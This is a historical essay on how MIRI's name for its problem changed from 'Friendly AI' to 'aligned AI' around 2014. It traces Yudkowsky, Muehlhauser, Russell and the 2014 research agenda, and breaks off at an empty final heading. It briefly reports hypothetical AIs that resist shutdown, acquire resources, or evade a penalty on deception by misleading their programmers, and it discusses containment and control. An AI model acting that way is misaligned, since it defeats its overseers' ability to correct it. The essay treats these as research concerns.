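# How "Friendly AI" gave way to "AI alignment" as the field's name

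## "Friendly AI" and the Singularity Institute's new name in 2013

"AI alignment" is now the usual name for the problem of making very capable artificial intelligence turn out well for people. Until 2014, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem full time, and the institute he had founded called it "Friendly AI". By the end of that year the institute was using the term "aligned" AI, a word it credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

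Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describes its first mission as building safe advanced AI because of the enormous good such a system could do. It later turned from hastening advanced AI to studying the dangers, though Burden finds the date of this change unclear. Both aims drew on the idea of an intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good had proposed decades earlier. He argued that a machine clever enough to design better machines could improve itself repeatedly and far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky expected the first AI to do this to have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world, so everything would depend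 on how it used that power.

### The definition of 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean producing actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He set no upper limit on the AI's ability, so the term covered machines far more capable than humans. He therefore ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force.

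By "Friendly", Yudkowsky meant outward behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly, however the programmers achieved it. He did not mean to imply a "particular internal solution, such as duplicating the human friendship instincts". He capitalised the word to distinguish this sense from the everyday one, which suggests a machine with a kindly temperament.

He admitted that twenty futurists would give twenty different answers about which behaviour counts as Friendly. Most cases of an AI killing a human would be unFriendly, but he allowed for extenuating circumstances, as with a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has asked for it. He thought some disagreements would turn out to be questions of fact. For example, on an imaginary planet where people fight politically over which side of the road to drive on, a Friendly traffic controller would send cars to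 whichever side produces fewer accidents. He also thought that probably at least 95% of people would agree that exterminating humanity to solve a mathematical problem is unFriendly, which gave the programmers one definite target.

Many designs could satisfy a definition of this kind, but the same nearly book-length text argued for Yudkowsky's own, in which the AI itself would want to be Friendly. He was dismissive of proposals for unbreakable laws or restraints, which he attributed to an "adversarial attitude". "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. His glossary gave "Friendly AI" three meanings: a field of study, an AI designed to be Friendly, and an AI that is currently Friendly. Under the second, he added that within *Creating Friendly AI* the term meant an AI with his proposed architecture, so readers who approved of the field but disliked the architecture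 had the same phrase for both.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The early theory was weak on what a Friendly AI should aim at. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2005) objected that the institute's guidelines had relied on words such as "good" and "valid" without defining them. He thought a newer proposal removed this ambiguity but left other objections unanswered and raised new ones.

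That proposal was coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presented it as an update to the part of Friendly AI theory that defines Friendliness. He began with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Handing Fred box A honours his decision, but in a plain sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this second kind of wanting Fred's volition. CEV extends the idea beyond a single missing fact. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they would like to be, and had matured further together.

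The word "coherent" refers to agreement between people. The AI would act where the extrapolated wishes of humankind converge, and would act more readily to prevent something than to bring about a specific future. Yudkowsky thought a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so he did not intend a majority vote. If the wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, a young Friendly AI was to leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

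Yudkowsky thought the hardest part of the work was designing a goal that would stay fixed while the AI rewrote itself and would not accidentally lead it to wipe out humanity. He suggested that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He called arguments about what Friendliness should contain "easy, fun, and distracting".

Even so, the name became associated with CEV. In a later wiki entry, *Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky defines it as an old term for an advanced AI aligned with some idealised version of humane values, such as extrapolated volition. He adds that the term has come to suggest a machine with considerable authority over itself. By this account, an AI that considers only short-term objectives is neither Friendly nor unFriendly. Under the 2001 wording, such an AI could have been Friendly if it made real-world plans and benefited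 people.

### Complaints about the term before 2014

*Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (ChrisHallquist, 2012) collected the conflicting definitions of the term in one place. It was posted on 20 May 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site through which the institute had built up much of its following. ChrisHallquist had read a remark by Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible", and asked for the term to be "tabooed", the site's jargon for giving up a word for a while and saying what one means in other words. The institute's website defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity, and Muehlhauser presumably did not mean that the very idea of a beneficial AI might be incoherent.

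Other definitions were also in use. In a paper on global risks, Yudkowsky had written of "an AI created with specified motivations". Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had written of AI systems designed to be low-risk. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had required a stable and desirable utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes and that the AI tries to maximise. This last definition excludes safe AIs that work in some other way.

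Writers also switched between meanings of "friendly" within a single paper. Armstrong and his co-authors argued that anyone who could design a friendly "Oracle", an AI restricted to answering questions, could most likely design a friendly AI without that restriction. ChrisHallquist pointed out that this makes sense if "friendly" means having a safe utility function, but doesn't follow if it means low risk. Armstrong replied in the comments that they had meant a utility-based AI. He said "low risk" reflected his view that the real challenge is surviving a superintelligent AI, and that the pleasant things are easy to add afterwards.

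ChrisHallquist feared that sliding between the broad and narrow senses of "Friendly AI" might "end up taking the place of an argument" for the narrow one. Someone can agree that AI ought to benefit people without agreeing that it should maximise a utility function, let alone one derived from extrapolated human values.

Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the institute, answered with quotations that show the same split over a decade. Yudkowsky had mostly used the general sense. But in 2002 Ben Goertzel, who worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do intellectual work across most fields, had called Friendly AI "one particular approach to instilling AGI's with morality" and presented his own alongside it. By 2006 he was defining it broadly, as powerful AIs that are beneficent and neither malevolent nor indifferent. Mark Waser must have meant a particular design in 2011, when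 he advertised a rival scheme as simpler, safer and wiser than "Friendly AI", partly because that design depended on calculating CEV by an algorithm nobody had discovered.

Muehlhauser replied that if something like CEV is the only way to get a superintelligent AI that benefits humanity, and nobody ever makes sense of combining and extrapolating human values, then Friendly AI in the broad sense would be out of reach because the narrow idea had failed. This position is coherent, but it assumes that only something like CEV would work, which doesn't follow from the meaning of "Friendly AI".

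A harsher commenter, PhilGoetz, said the term's purpose was to make people agree that Friendly AI is good before they know what it means. Another, fubarobfusco, replied that nobody can say exactly what an undiscovered algorithm is, because fully knowing what "quicksort" means already requires knowing how to sort a list that way. PhilGoetz answered that "Friendly AI" corresponds to what one wants from the algorithm, which one can state in advance. Yudkowsky's 2001 definition supports this point, since it described the behaviour he wanted and left the means open. PhilGoetz offered no evidence for the claim about the term's purpose.

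### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

The first name the institute considered changing was its own, because of the word "Singularity". It had recently asked LessWrong readers to name a spin-off for rationality training, in *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!*, and a reader's suggestion, the Center for Applied Rationality, had won. On 19 June 2012 it asked them for names again, in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. The post opens with a story about a possible supporter who sent the institute's summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading the summary, sent back a critique of Ray Kurzweil's curves of accelerating technological change.

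The institute used "Singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion, which does not depend on accelerating change. But Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* had led most people to associate the word with accelerating change. The post offered four alternatives "without trying too hard", among them the Center for AI Safety and the I. J. Good Institute, and none contained "Friendly". Some readers proposed names that did, and others objected that outsiders would misunderstand the technical term. The post said the institute would "almost certainly" not change its name within a year, but it did so in a little over seven months.

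The sale of the institute's brand hastened the change of name. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a Californian teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit, the annual AI conference that the institute had run since 2006. It had also bought the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. The institute was to carry on under a new name and help produce the Summit in some later years. Muehlhauser explained that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that a new name would prevent confusion between the two organisations. MIRI's own announcements mention only the need to avoid confusion. The institute could not keep its old name after selling the brand, but the June post shows that it also had its own reasons for dropping it.

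MIRI announced its new name on 30 January 2013, "after much discussion and market research". It reported advice from that research but no figures. Researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that a name should leave room for an organisation's activities to change. So when people complained that the new name does not describe the institute's work in any detail, MIRI replied that this was "a feature, not a bug". It pointed to the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute, whose names are just as unspecific. The new name was also easy to spell and pronounce, and MIRI thought it suited an organisation moving towards technical research. The institute's mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

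The institute had begun its shift to research before it changed its name. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that for 12 years the institute had largely worked on "movement-building", through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. He added that it now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them, if it could pay them. The Summit had gone to Singularity University and rationality training to the new centre, leaving research as MIRI's one activity. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* drew attention to the research and research advisers on the new website's home page.

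### Whether the renaming ended "Friendly AI"

The institute took a plainer name in 2013 and had a different term for its subject by the end of 2014, but these were separate changes. One detail does suggest a link. In December 2012 the institute described a week of work in November by Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász as a "Friendly AI math workshop". A few months later, MIRI's *March Newsletter* referred to the same event as "(what we now call) the 1st MIRI Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection". That title is more likely to appeal to mathematicians, and may owe something to the same thinking as the institute's new name. But it describes the topic of one series of workshops, and did not replace "Friendly AI" as the name of the whole problem.

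The term "Friendly AI" survived elsewhere. The Singularity Institute gave up its name in the sale of the Summit, but most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", as it had told its supporters in December. On the day of the renaming, MIRI (2013) posted a conversation with Yudkowsky about one of the "open problems in Friendly AI" and another about mathematicians who might join a Friendly AI team. Later that year it published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which includes a note on the authors describing Yudkowsky as the foremost researcher on Friendly AI.

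Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky were still using the term "Friendly AI" nine months after the name change. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) transcribes a meeting in October 2013 at which they defended MIRI's plans to three sceptical outsiders: the donor adviser Holden Karnofsky, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysics researcher. Asked what came next, Yudkowsky said that he needed to "describe a bunch of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible", perhaps with a first draft on Facebook. Muehlhauser expected some strategic insights to come only from doing "Friendly AI research".

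The visitors also used the term, to mean a machine that MIRI might build. Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about building its own. Amodei imagined that Google had used statistical learning to build and release a visual system as good as the human visual cortex, and asked whether Yudkowsky would be comfortable "sticking" it into "your Friendly AI". Yudkowsky was basically comfortable with this, provided that the algorithm was well understood and made no policy decisions. He was much more pessimistic about building a powerful system first and trying to add a Friendly architecture afterwards.

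## June 2014: the search for a better term

Muehlhauser, still MIRI's executive director, publicly raised the question of replacing "Friendly AI" on 15 June 2014, in a short post titled *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2014), which he copied from his blog to LessWrong. He wrote that "Friendly AI" was the most established name for what MIRI studied and had some advantages, which he didn't list. But he objected that it might suggest MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the anxious, polite robot from *Star Wars*, and that it sounded a bit whimsical for serious research.

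Muehlhauser wanted a name that outsiders would take seriously, so he went through the candidates one at a time and imagined what a sceptical listener would say to each. He did not address the term's association with CEV or ChrisHallquist's complaint, made two years earlier, that "Friendly AI" had too many definitions.

### Muehlhauser's candidates

| Candidate | In its favour | Muehlhauser's objection |
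|---|---|---|
| AGI safety, or safe AGI | Easier to interpret than "Friendly AI"; the public likes being safe, and governments like to say they fund safety | Listeners may answer that nobody could make such a powerful system safe |
| High-assurance AGI | A close analogy to MIRI's work | Nobody will believe that an AGI could offer so much assurance |
| AGI control, or superintelligence control | Brings to mind containment, which sounds feasible | May sound like a defence of enslaving sentient robots |
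| Ethical AGI | None given | Sounds too philosophical, seems to assume moral realism, and puts most of the work in the wrong place |
| Beneficial AGI | Better than "ethical AGI" | Sounds like cranks writing about niceness without any mathematics |

A friend had warned Muehlhauser that AI researchers would hear "safe AGI" as an accusation that their own work was unsafe. Muehlhauser had never seen anyone react this way to "AGI safety", and researchers already discussed "safe reinforcement learning" (making systems that learn from rewards behave safely) without upsetting their colleagues. He worried more that people would dismiss the whole programme as a pipe dream. He answered that long, hard work had made many seemingly impossible things feasible, and that the whole world would not promise never to build AGI just because it is hard to make safe, so MIRI would try for a few decades and see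 what it could discover. He admitted that this was probably not very reassuring.

"High-assurance" is a computer science term for a system built from the ground up to give unusually strong guarantees of safety or security, because lives or billions of dollars depend on it. Muehlhauser's examples were autopilots and Mars rover software. MIRI was asking what an AGI designed this way would look like. Engineers can give strong guarantees for the European Train Control System's software because it does a relatively limited job, but Muehlhauser thought people would quite reasonably doubt that anyone could come near that with an AGI. To him, the phrase sounded a bit like "Totally safe all-powerful demon lord."

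Muehlhauser took "control" from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which uses "the control problem" to mean the difficulty of keeping a superintelligent system from causing harm. The word suggests confining an AI, which most people find more plausible than an unconfined AI that is somehow safe. Muehlhauser did not think containment was likely to be the final solution, but he was content for people to find that out later. He worried that some listeners would accuse him of repeating the mistakes of slave owners. He thought conscious machines would obviously have moral value and also favoured methods of control, but explaining how these views fit together would take time.

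Muehlhauser saw several faults in "Ethical AGI". It evoked philosophy, which he thought people widely regard as confused and unproductive. It also seemed to presuppose moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, which many intelligent people reject. And it implied that most of the work lies in choosing the AI's goals, which he did not believe. "Beneficial AGI" avoided some of these difficulties but, like "Friendly AI", did not sound like mathematics or engineering. "AGI safety" was his "least-disliked term", though he wished he knew of better ones.

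Nearly all of these objections are about image. The complaint that "ethical AGI" misrepresents where the work lies is about substance, since a newcomer who took the name literally would misunderstand the research. The case against "high-assurance AGI" is less clear-cut, because Muehlhauser thought the analogy was good but marked the term down for being hard to believe. Yet he was ready to accept "control", which gave a somewhat misleading first impression, as long as it made people willing to listen.

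### The defence of "Friendly AI"

A long reply under Muehlhauser's post, almost certainly by Yudkowsky, took the other side. Its author complained that people attributed to MIRI an argument he had "repeatedly repudiated". Muehlhauser addressed him as the person who had picked the name "Friendly AI", but added "or was it Bostrom?" in brackets.

Yudkowsky's first objection to "safe AI" was that it suggests AIs are dangerous for some mysterious reason, and that the remedy is a class of AIs that obey something like the First Law of Robotics, Isaac Asimov's fictional rule against harming humans. He thought the vast majority of self-improving AIs would have utility functions indifferent to people. Such AIs would neither hate nor love people, but could use the atoms people are made of for something else.

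If that is right, engineers have no short list of threats to patch. Nor can they install a "conscience module" in an otherwise fine AI, so that it still cares only about making paperclips but harms nobody in the process. They would need to build an AI from the ground up with goals very close to an idealised version of those of the people it serves. Only this would rule out every "perverse instantiation", meaning a way of fulfilling an instruction that the people who gave it would never have wanted.

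Yudkowsky presented this as his main "image" reason for disliking the term, but it is also a substantive objection. If he is right about how such AIs would behave, the word "safe" leads people to expect the wrong kind of research.

His other argument was only about image. He called "safe" a "technophobic codeword" and asked readers to imagine someone campaigning for "safe nuclear power plants, instead of the nuclear plants we have now". If the speaker was from a power company, opponents of nuclear power would answer that no clever valve makes a plant safe, and even supporters would know that the plants were not perfectly safe but would have to keep quiet about it. If the speaker was from outside the industry, supporters would suspect a trick to make good modern plants sound unsafe by comparison. He could not imagine the security expert Bruce Schneier backing anything called "safe computing",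 because everyone in that field knows better.

This mattered to MIRI because, by Yudkowsky's account, most of its supporters came from pro-technology backgrounds. They had watched campaigners against nuclear power and genetically modified food demand more and more safety until, as they saw it, a useful technology had almost died out. When such people heard "safety", they expected a demand for unlimited spending on tiny risks. Yudkowsky thought this was why so many people believed MIRI was arguing for extremely expensive measures on the mere chance that AI might be dangerous, reasoning he had repeatedly rejected.

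"Friendly AI", on the other hand, was meant "to just not sound like anything, more or less". He suggested that if MIRI wanted a more technical term, it should not sound like anything either, and might come from Greek or Latin roots. Failing that, he preferred "high-assurance AI" to "safe AI", because it at least implied designing a system from scratch to support certain guarantees. Its weakness was that it did not convey that a low-assurance AI would almost certainly kill people.

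He also objected to the word "guarantee". When Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI sought the strongest safety guarantees possible, he replied that MIRI sought adequate ones, "which is much harder". Muehlhauser accepted the correction but could not see how "adequate" could be harder than "strongest possible". The likely answer is that researchers can always achieve the strongest guarantee possible, but it may still be too weak to prevent the disaster, which an adequate guarantee must do.

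MIRI had similarly argued in 2013 that it was an advantage for its own new name not to describe its work in detail. But "Friendly" is an ordinary English word, and people still read it in its everyday sense despite the capital letter Yudkowsky had given it in 2001. One reader of the 2014 post said that in their experience people took "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that is your friend, or one that obeys orders. Another thought it now sounded like a companion robot, a product that had hardly existed when Yudkowsky coined the term. The same reader liked the idea of a name that did not sound like anything and suggested "Certus-AI", from a Latin word translated as "dependable", but someone pointed out that it might remind people of "certifiable".

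### Muehlhauser's answer

Muehlhauser replied that he still thought "AGI safety" was the best term he had, or "AI safety" for audiences that did not know what "AGI" meant. He stressed the difference between "safe AGI" and "AGI safety". Schneier might not support "safe computing", but he happily worked in a field called "computer security", and so did many technology enthusiasts. That kind of name implies only that people are working to provide a reasonable amount of security. Enthusiasts want their self-driving cars to be reasonably safe, like everyone else, and nobody he knew took "safety" to mean infinite spending on tiny risks.

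This answers the complaint about perfection well and the one about code words partly, but it is a weaker answer to the argument that "safety" suggests a patch. Muehlhauser agreed that this was more of a concern, but thought it a small one. He compared "AGI safety" to a rung on Wittgenstein's ladder, which one no longer needs after climbing it. Once people accepted AGI safety as a reasonable subject, MIRI could explain that it meant designing the whole system to behave well. He pointed out that engineers often build other safety-critical autonomous systems from the ground up too, because almost every possible design does something unintended in some situation. Even most computer scientists did not know this, so MIRI would have to explain it whatever name it used.

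He also thought Yudkowsky was worrying about the wrong audience. In his view, a shortage of brilliant researchers was holding MIRI back, and if it could attract them, money from technology enthusiasts and others would follow. He thought a "whimsical home-brewed term" made recruitment harder, especially alongside other warning signs, such as a tone that was shockingly arrogant by academic standards and an apparent lack of familiarity with related work. This is frank criticism from the head of an institute in a public reply to its founder, and it suggests that the name was only part of MIRI's trouble with academics.

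A commenter whom Muehlhauser calls Toby had written that "Friendly AI" had become "something of an albatross around our necks". Toby talked with parts of the UK government about the risks of AGI and could never use the term there without seriously undermining the case. This left people in the field with no usable name for their work. Toby did not blame whoever had chosen the term, since as far as Toby recalled it had not been meant to win over policymakers or academics. But Toby thought that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, should promote another term and that it was not too late to do so. Muehlhauser cited this comment in his answer, but acknowledged that Yudkowsky was less interested than he was in reaching policymakers.

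Neither side had much evidence. Toby knew the audience first-hand, but he was predicting how officials would react and did not describe a meeting where they had reacted badly to the term. Muehlhauser called "Friendly AI" a "non-starter for many smart and/or influential people" without naming any of them. Yudkowsky was also generalising about how enthusiasts hear "safety", and Muehlhauser said he had not seen it happen. Still, Toby and Muehlhauser both spent time trying to interest outsiders in the subject, and they agreed about the effect of the name.

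### Whether "safe" and "Friendly" meant the same thing

Some other commenters on Muehlhauser's post asked whether the candidate terms all named the same project. One pointed out that an AGI could be safe without being Friendly, and that a Friendly AGI might not be safe in the way a securely confined unFriendly one is. This commenter took "safe" to mean changing the status quo as little as possible, and "control" to mean restraining something hostile. By that standard, the safest AGI would only automate work people already do and never exceed what humans could manage on their own. The commenter thought this might satisfy governments and the well-off, but wanted a Friendly AGI that surpassed humans at achieving human goals.

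A second reader disliked "safe AGI" because it seemed to include AIs that were unFriendly but too stupid to be dangerous. Someone answered that the average person would not think of this, since "AGI" suggests something very intelligent. The reply was that "safety research" implies preventing a system from causing harm while it pursues its goal, not getting it to achieve that goal. "AGI safety" could then sound like work on stopping a possibly unFriendly AGI from becoming powerful. This is close to Yudkowsky's objection about patches, and choosing "AGI safety" over "safe AGI" does not address it.

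Muehlhauser's own main worry about "safety", that listeners would say safe AGI is impossible, troubled people less. One commenter wrote that once a listener says this, half of the work is done, and the other half is persuading them that people have to attempt it anyway. Another would have asked the listener whether it was any more possible to stop everyone else in the world from building an unsafe AI.

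"High-assurance AGI" also found support. One reader decided to use it instead of "Friendly AI" from then on, because people already know what high-assurance software is and the term might cover approaches beyond the traditional Friendly AI ones. Some doubted that the general public knew the phrase, and others thought it sounded like office jargon. "Secure AI" would appeal to organisations with money, but people would take it to mean an AI that is well protected against hackers. "Machine ethics" was already in use elsewhere, but the commenter who mentioned it felt that it emphasised separating the moral questions from the technical ones.

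The search began before Muehlhauser's post. One commenter found a 2009 thread from the Singularity Institute's mailing list in which Anna Salamon and two others discussed "safely scalable AI", "humane AI", "benevolent AI" and "moral AI". Readers in 2014 added "stable", "benign", "human-compatible" and "human-valuing", among others. Neither Muehlhauser nor any commenter proposed "alignment". Yudkowsky's reply described an AI with goals very close to those of the people it serves, but he had no short name for that relationship except the term Muehlhauser wanted to replace.

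## Late 2014: Russell's "value alignment" and MIRI's change of term

By 20 November 2014, five months after Muehlhauser's post, drafts of MIRI's research agenda used the term "aligned AI". MIRI credits the word to Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. The textbook's 2009 edition cited Yudkowsky and mentioned Friendly AI, so Russell knew MIRI's concern and its name for it. But in late 2014 he used the ordinary vocabulary of AI research and described the problem as one of "value alignment".

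### Russell's argument

Russell set out the problem that November in a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In *The Myth Of AI*, which the website Edge published on 14 November, Lanier (2014) argued that fears of a machine takeover were a new form of religion. He asked readers to imagine cheap, 3D-printed assassination drones. He thought it would make little difference whether terrorists or an algorithm sent them out, so society should worry about the drones and not the algorithm. Edge invited other thinkers to comment in up to 500 words.

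Russell began his comment with nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction that made it possible. Russell did not claim this proved anything about AI. According to *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a summary by CSER, a Cambridge research centre he advised, he thought people needed only "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster.

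Russell's argument had two parts, which Taylor et al. (2016) later quoted in another MIRI agenda. First, a machine's objective "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", which are very hard to pin down. Second, any sufficiently capable machine will try to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. People can switch off a weak machine whose objective is slightly wrong, but a capable one would have reason to stop them.

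In the slides for a talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell explains why a slightly wrong objective can lead to a very bad result. If designers leave something people value out of the objective, the best policy for meeting that objective often pushes the missing thing to an extreme. Suppose a self-driving car's objective counts only journey time. The car will frighten its passengers or endanger pedestrians as much as necessary to save a second, because neither counts against its objective. Russell's own comparison was with King Midas, who got exactly the golden touch he had asked for.

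In a second short piece for Edge, apparently from early 2015, Russell distinguished between being better at making decisions and making better decisions. AI researchers had worked hard on the first and treated the objective as something other people supply. If the result was bad, they could blame the objective rather than the machine. Russell objected that nobody would accept this excuse from a person.

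He suggested a form of inverse reinforcement learning as the remedy. He and Andrew Ng had published a paper on the technique in 2000. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply a numerical score, called the reward, and the machine learns what behaviour maximises it. The inverse version assumes that a person is pursuing some reward, and the machine infers that reward from the person's behaviour.

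In Russell's example, a domestic robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. A robot with an English owner learns that tea is desirable in all circumstances. Each robot learns what its owner wants so that it can help, perhaps by putting the kettle on, but doesn't come to want a drink itself.

Russell did not think this would be easy, because people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and their values vary from place to place. No one knew how much more damage a small error would do as machines became more capable, either. But he pointed out that people have left an enormous record of what they do and what they think of each other's actions. Companies would also have to solve part of the problem before they could sell household robots and self-driving cars. And if a machine started out very unsure of what people value,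 and was averse to risk, it ought to question them at length before doing anything serious.

In both Edge pieces, Russell wanted AI researchers to change their goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He compared this with nuclear fusion, where containment is an intrinsic part of the research. He thought it would be a mistake for governments to regulate basic AI research, given how much good AI could do.

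### MIRI's documents from October to December

MIRI was still using the term "Friendly AI" on 18 October 2014, when its *New paper* (2014) announced a report on "corrigibility", an AI's tendency to cooperate when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. The announcement called this "a new problem area in Friendly AI research" and described the report's three MIRI authors, Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, as the institute's "Friendly AI research team".

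In 2020 Rob Bensinger, a member of MIRI's staff, answered a question on LessWrong, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, and added in a footnote that drafts of MIRI's agenda apparently still said "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. The writers had already used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", so "aligned" was an ordinary adjective in MIRI's writing before it became part of a name.

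MIRI's public posts changed more slowly. On 18 November, Muehlhauser answered several contributors to the Edge discussion in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). He still used "AGI safety", the term he had disliked least in June. MIRI later added a note that Russell had now replied to Lanier too. Russell's essay therefore came out on 18 November at the earliest, and MIRI's drafters had at most two days to read it before they changed their wording.

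On 23 December, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) introduced the finished agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein (2014). They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests", or simply "aligned", if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They also use "superintelligence alignment" as the name of a field, and end by calling for significant research on it as soon as possible. Neither "AI alignment" nor "Friendly AI" appears in the body of the agenda.

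Soares and Fallenstein divided the problem into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct their inevitable mistakes. Most of the agenda is about the first challenge, including how an agent should reason about a world that it is part of and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

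The agenda's last research topic, "The Value Learning Problem", is Russell's subject. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a system that sets out to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping people to experiment on. Engineers would have to make such a system pursue the goal its designers intended, as well as understand it. As an analogy, they pointed out that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. They thought that inverse reinforcement learning was a good start but that it left many questions unanswered.

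MIRI's agenda gave only a paragraph to the idea at the centre of CEV, what people would want if they had more information and more time to think, and described the difficulties as still largely philosophical. In June Muehlhauser had objected to the term "ethical AGI" partly because it implied that most of the work lay in choosing an AI's goals. "Friendly AI" had come to suggest something similar to readers who associated it with CEV. The agenda gave the whole problem a name without that association and treated the choice of goals as a small part of it.

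The new word was not perfectly clear either. Under the agenda's definition, an aligned system is already reliable. Yet the agenda also describes reliable, error-tolerant designs as beneficial only if they are "aligned with human interests", where the word can refer only to the system's goals. The agenda therefore contains both the broad and narrow senses that people later argued over.

### Why "alignment"

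In his 2020 answer, Bensinger explains that MIRI left out Russell's word "value" because it did not want people to "equate the value learning problem with the whole alignment problem". This fits the agenda, in which a machine could learn exactly what people value and still do harm, for example by reasoning badly about the successor it was building.

Bensinger also found "value alignment" confusing. It can suggest that people and machines both have values that need to be brought together. But in everyday speech "values" are associated more with humans, and Yudkowsky had used the word specifically for humanity's true preferences. Bensinger thought "goals" and "preferences" were more neutral.

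Despite this reasoning, MIRI evidently had no rule against using Russell's phrase. In July 2016 it announced that it would work on a further agenda called "Value Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems". Still, the layout of the 2014 agenda suggests that the distinction between the whole problem and the part about values mattered to MIRI from the beginning.

Yudkowsky (2015) explained the choice of word in *AI alignment*, a page on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult subjects. He began the page in March 2015 and updated it in January 2017. He defined AI alignment as the research topic of how to develop sufficiently advanced machine intelligences so that running them produces good outcomes in the real world. The word was meant to suggest pointing an AI in a direction, just as a rocket has to be pointed once it is built.

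He thought "control problem" could sound adversarial, as if the AI already had the wrong goals and someone had to fight it. He also objected that "AI safety" makes good behaviour sound like an extra. Engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety", because building a bridge already means building one that stays up. Russell made the same point with his comparison to containment in fusion research, as did Yudkowsky in June when he objected that "safe AI" suggests adding a conscience to an otherwise finished machine.

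These two comparisons do not fit together well. Building a rocket and pointing it are separate jobs, but Yudkowsky insisted that the problem does *not* divide into building an advanced AI and then getting it to produce good outcomes. "Alignment" can also suggest a finished machine that needs adjusting. The page was written after the decision it explains, so it is better evidence of what Yudkowsky liked about the word than of how MIRI chose it.

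He and Soares still objected to the term "control" a decade later. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that "AI control" sounds like making an AI "that wants bad stuff" and then forcing it to do good. They see the task as creating an AI that is "friendly from the start", using the adjective from "Friendly AI" in lowercase.

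*Corrigibility* had given a technical version of this objection. In the version for a January 2015 workshop, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) considered an AI that would score higher if its programmers misunderstood its goals. If the programmers subtracted points for deception, the AI would still gain from misleading them, so it would search for ways to do so that their definition of "deception" did not cover. They compared the penalty to fitting a cooling device to a toaster that burns bread, instead of changing the toaster's design. They thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot".

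This is a good argument against relying on restraint alone, but a weaker one against Bostrom's term. His "control problem" included shaping an AI's goals as well as limiting its powers, so the complaint is about how "control" sounds. MIRI had not given up on restraint, since Soares and Fallenstein listed reliable containment among the research that could prove fruitful.

Muehlhauser's original worry, that "Friendly AI" put outsiders off, hardly appears in these explanations. But a LessWrong reader discussing Russell's essay thought that "AI value alignment problem" or "AI goal alignment problem" would make industry more receptive to MIRI. A company whose trading software rewrote itself would want proof that the new version still had the goal of making money, and could pay for research on that without taking any view about the fate of humanity. Russell's use of similar language probably also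 helped. Muehlhauser had complained in June of a "home-brewed term", a criticism that would be hard to make of a phrase from the co-author of the field's main textbook.

### Who coined the term

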